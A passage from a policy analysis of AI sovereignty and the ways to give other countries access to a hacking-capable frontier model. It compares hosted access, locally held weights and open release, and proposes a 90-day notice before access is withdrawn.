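Other governments are trying to depend less on American suppliers, an aim they often call AI sovereignty. RUSI describes a European Commission package to support European AI tools and computing infrastructure, and a British group including BAE Systems and Babcock that plans the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". It also lists regional projects such as Latam-GPT in Latin America, SEA-LION in South-East Asia and UlizaLlama in Africa. The June order strengthened the case for such projects but did not create them. Chile's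 president had announced Latam-GPT in February, and the European package must have been in preparation before the order.

Regional models can serve languages and local needs that American developers neglect, and the US government cannot cut off access to them. But they are unlikely to replace Mythos for finding software flaws. The best open-weight model is a more realistic fallback for that work. Britain's institute placed it four to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks. If access to Mythos were cut off, a country with suitable chips and trained staff would then lose several months of progress instead of the whole capability.

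Many of these fallbacks come from China. Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America. According to a commentary in Business Standard, Chinese models will not stay open and easy to adapt forever. Beijing's proposed export licences make that more plausible.

### Three ways to give another country access

| | Hosted access | Weights held in the recipient country | Open release |
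|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit delivered | The newest model, with little hardware or expertise | A private service that can survive a broken connection, for a country with chips and staff | A model for everyone, including countries with nothing to offer, but usually months behind the frontier |
| Power to withdraw | The supplier or its government, within hours | Depends on who holds the decryption key; the supplier can always withhold updates | Nobody |
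| Misuse risk | Lowest, because the supplier can monitor and block | Higher, because the holder may remove safeguards or lose the weights to a thief | Highest, because anyone can remove the safeguards |

The supplier can stop misuse by cutting off the recipient's access, but this arrangement leaves the recipient dependent on the supplier. The recipient fears being cut off for reasons unrelated to misuse. Even a trustworthy recipient adds some danger, since a cyber agency that finds a flaw in order to fix it could also use it to spy.

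Holding the weights abroad does not fully protect either the supplier or the recipient. A supplier that keeps the decryption key can refuse to unlock the model the next time the server restarts, while a recipient that keeps the key has a usable copy that the supplier cannot recall. Splitting the key among several countries would not stop whoever controls the running server from copying the weights. The recipient would also need security strong enough to stop at least criminals and insiders, which would rule out many of the countries with the most to gain.

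For a model as good at hacking as Mythos, hosted access is therefore the better choice, provided the terms make withdrawal less arbitrary. A developer could promise public bodies 90 days' notice before it ends their access, except when it has evidence of misuse. Its government would have to make the same promise, because an export order overrides any contract. Ninety days would give a Danish hospital network, for instance, time to move its security work to an open-weight model it had already installed and tested.
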